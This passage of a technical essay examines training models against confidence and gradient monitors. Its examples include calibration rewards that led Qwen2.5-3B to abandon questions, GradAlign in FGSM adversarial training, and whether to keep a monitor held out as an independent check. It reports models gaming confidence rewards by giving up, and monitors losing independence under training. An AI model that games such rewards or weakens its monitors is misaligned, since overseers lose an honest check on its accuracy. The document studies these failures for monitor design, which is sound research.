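|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 42.0% | 0.551 | 0.53 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 41.7% | 0.064 | 0.75 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 28.6% | 0.041 | 0.89 |
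| Correctness minus logarithmic score | 9.5% | 0.024 | 0.97 |
| Minus Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.005 | – |

Further down the table, the confidence measures improve while accuracy falls. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence is wrong but perfectly calibrated, and such an answer is easy to rank below an attempted one. Doubling the weight of the Brier score cut accuracy from 20.3% to 9.6% on the hardest questions and from 63.2% to 53.0% on the easiest. The low confidence is justified, so this isn't hidden uncertainty, and some developers might prefer a model that declines to guess. But a developer who looked only at the confidence measures would have chosen a model that had stopped attempting many questions.

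The incentive to give up did not always have this effect. Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, kept 42.0% accuracy with the logarithmic reward, compared with 39.8% when rewarded only for correctness.

Some runs failed differently, with average stated confidence staying near 0.1 for hundreds of steps while accuracy improved. In one example, the model wrote in its analysis that a source directly supported its answer, yet gave a confidence of 10 out of 100. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model was using a scale from 0 to 10, and that the reward reinforced the mistake. For a model that is right 42% of the time, always stating 0.1 raises the expected Brier score by 0.10 over the best constant report, while always stating 1 raises it by 0.34.

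That explanation can't account for every stuck run, because one of them used the correctness-only reward, which ignored the stated confidence. The problem mostly disappeared when Tan and colleagues repeated the runs from the same starting model, and they used the repeats in their main comparison. A proper scoring rule determines which report is best, but training may not reach that report.

### Training gradients to agree with their neighbours

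A penalty on gradients can also make them more accurate. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added such a penalty, GradAlign, to FGSM training to prevent catastrophic overfitting. The penalty is one minus the cosine they had used to measure agreement between nearby gradients, so it is zero when the gradients point in the same direction. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy without an attack and under a 50-step PGD attack, for two limits on the change to each colour value.

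| Training | No attack, 8 levels | PGD, 8 levels | No attack, 16 levels | PGD, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

The collapse didn't occur even after 200 epochs of training. AutoAttack, which wasn't used in training, lowered accuracy to 44.54% at a perturbation limit of 8 levels and 20.56% at a limit of 16, so most of the measured robustness was real. The penalty requires double backpropagation, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. It brought no benefit on ImageNet at limits where plain FGSM training was already stable.

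GradAlign trains a network against a score computed from its own gradients, but it didn't produce the failures seen with other gradient penalties. One likely reason is that the score measures how closely the gradient at an input matches gradients at nearby inputs, and doesn't treat any particular gradient as a sign of confidence. The score is a cosine similarity, so shrinking every gradient by the same factor doesn't change it, and saturation alone doesn't improve it. The network also still had to classify the adversarial examples made from those gradients, with correct labels as targets.

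A similar penalty might keep a confidence monitor's gradients accurate, though GradAlign's results cover only input gradients. The penalty would not prevent overconfidence, because doubling the cat classifier's weights makes it more confident but leaves the cosine at 1. A developer would also need something like a proper scoring rule to control the confidence itself.

### Applying less pressure

If the monitor's score has only a small weight in the loss, the task loss can limit some distortions. In the earlier example of a model that is right 70% of the time, a gradient penalty with weight 0.1 moves the best stated probability only from 0.70 to about 0.704. But the task loss doesn't penalize rescaled layers or ignored features, so a small gradient penalty may produce the same distortion as a large one, only more slowly. A separate penalty on large weights would partly counteract this.

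Lowering the weight of a scoring term can also remove the incentive for distortion. When Tan and colleagues lowered the weight of the logarithmic score from 1 to 0.19, Qwen2.5-3B kept 41.9% accuracy instead of 9.5%. At the lower weight, giving up no longer earned more reward than an honest attempt at any confidence level the model could state.

Early stopping limits how long a model trains against the monitor. In FGSM training at 8 levels, Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept 36.35% accuracy under PGD, a stronger attack than the one used in training, by stopping before that accuracy collapsed. Multi-step training achieved much higher accuracy, and early stopping often reduced accuracy on unaltered images too. They used PGD tests to choose when to stop. Developers training against a confidence monitor would also need a separate test, because when language models were rewarded for self-certainty,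 it kept rising after their accuracy had begun to fall.

### Using a monitor in training or keeping it as a check

Training against a monitor is worthwhile only if it improves the models enough to make up for weakening the monitor. In the earlier example, one model in ten was sound, meaning that its confidence was well founded, and half of the models that passed a monitor that was not used in training were sound. If training makes the monitor useless, it must raise the share of sound models above 50% to improve on that result. If the monitor still passes 90% of sound models but now passes 40% of unsound ones instead of 10%, a share above 31% is enough.

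When most models are already sound, training against the monitor has to produce a higher share of sound models to be worthwhile. If 60% are sound at the start, a monitor kept out of training raises the share among accepted models to 93%. If training weakened the monitor without making it useless, more than 86% of all models would have to be sound after training to beat that figure.

Using the signal in training is cheaper than keeping it only as a check. In the first example, only 18 of every 100 models pass the check, so developers would train between five and six models for each one they accept. That may be affordable for small classifiers but not for large language models. A signal used only as a check also can't help a model learn, whereas Vigor's gradient reward improved accuracy in mathematics without using correct answers. When correct answers are available, *Beyond Binary Rewards*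 shows that training on confidence can improve a model's confidence estimates on unfamiliar questions, while training on correctness alone made them worse.

The main argument for keeping a monitor out of training is that it can detect faults the developers did not anticipate when they designed the training. Developers can start training on an unused monitor later, but they then can't restore its independence without returning to an earlier version of the model.

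A held-out monitor helps only if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the signal used in training. GradNorm would be a poor check on a model rewarded for self-certainty, because overconfidence raises both scores. Tramèr and colleagues used unseen networks as a check, but these were too similar to the fixed ones used in training to reveal how vulnerable their models were to stronger attacks. A better check would measure something different, such as whether repeated answers agree or how accurate the model is on labelled questions.

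Choosing between finished models by their monitor scores also makes those scores a less independent check. If ten models are equally good and their scores differ only by random error, the best score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. With 100 models it will be about 2.5. Developers who choose a model this way therefore need new questions, or another monitor, to find out how good it is.
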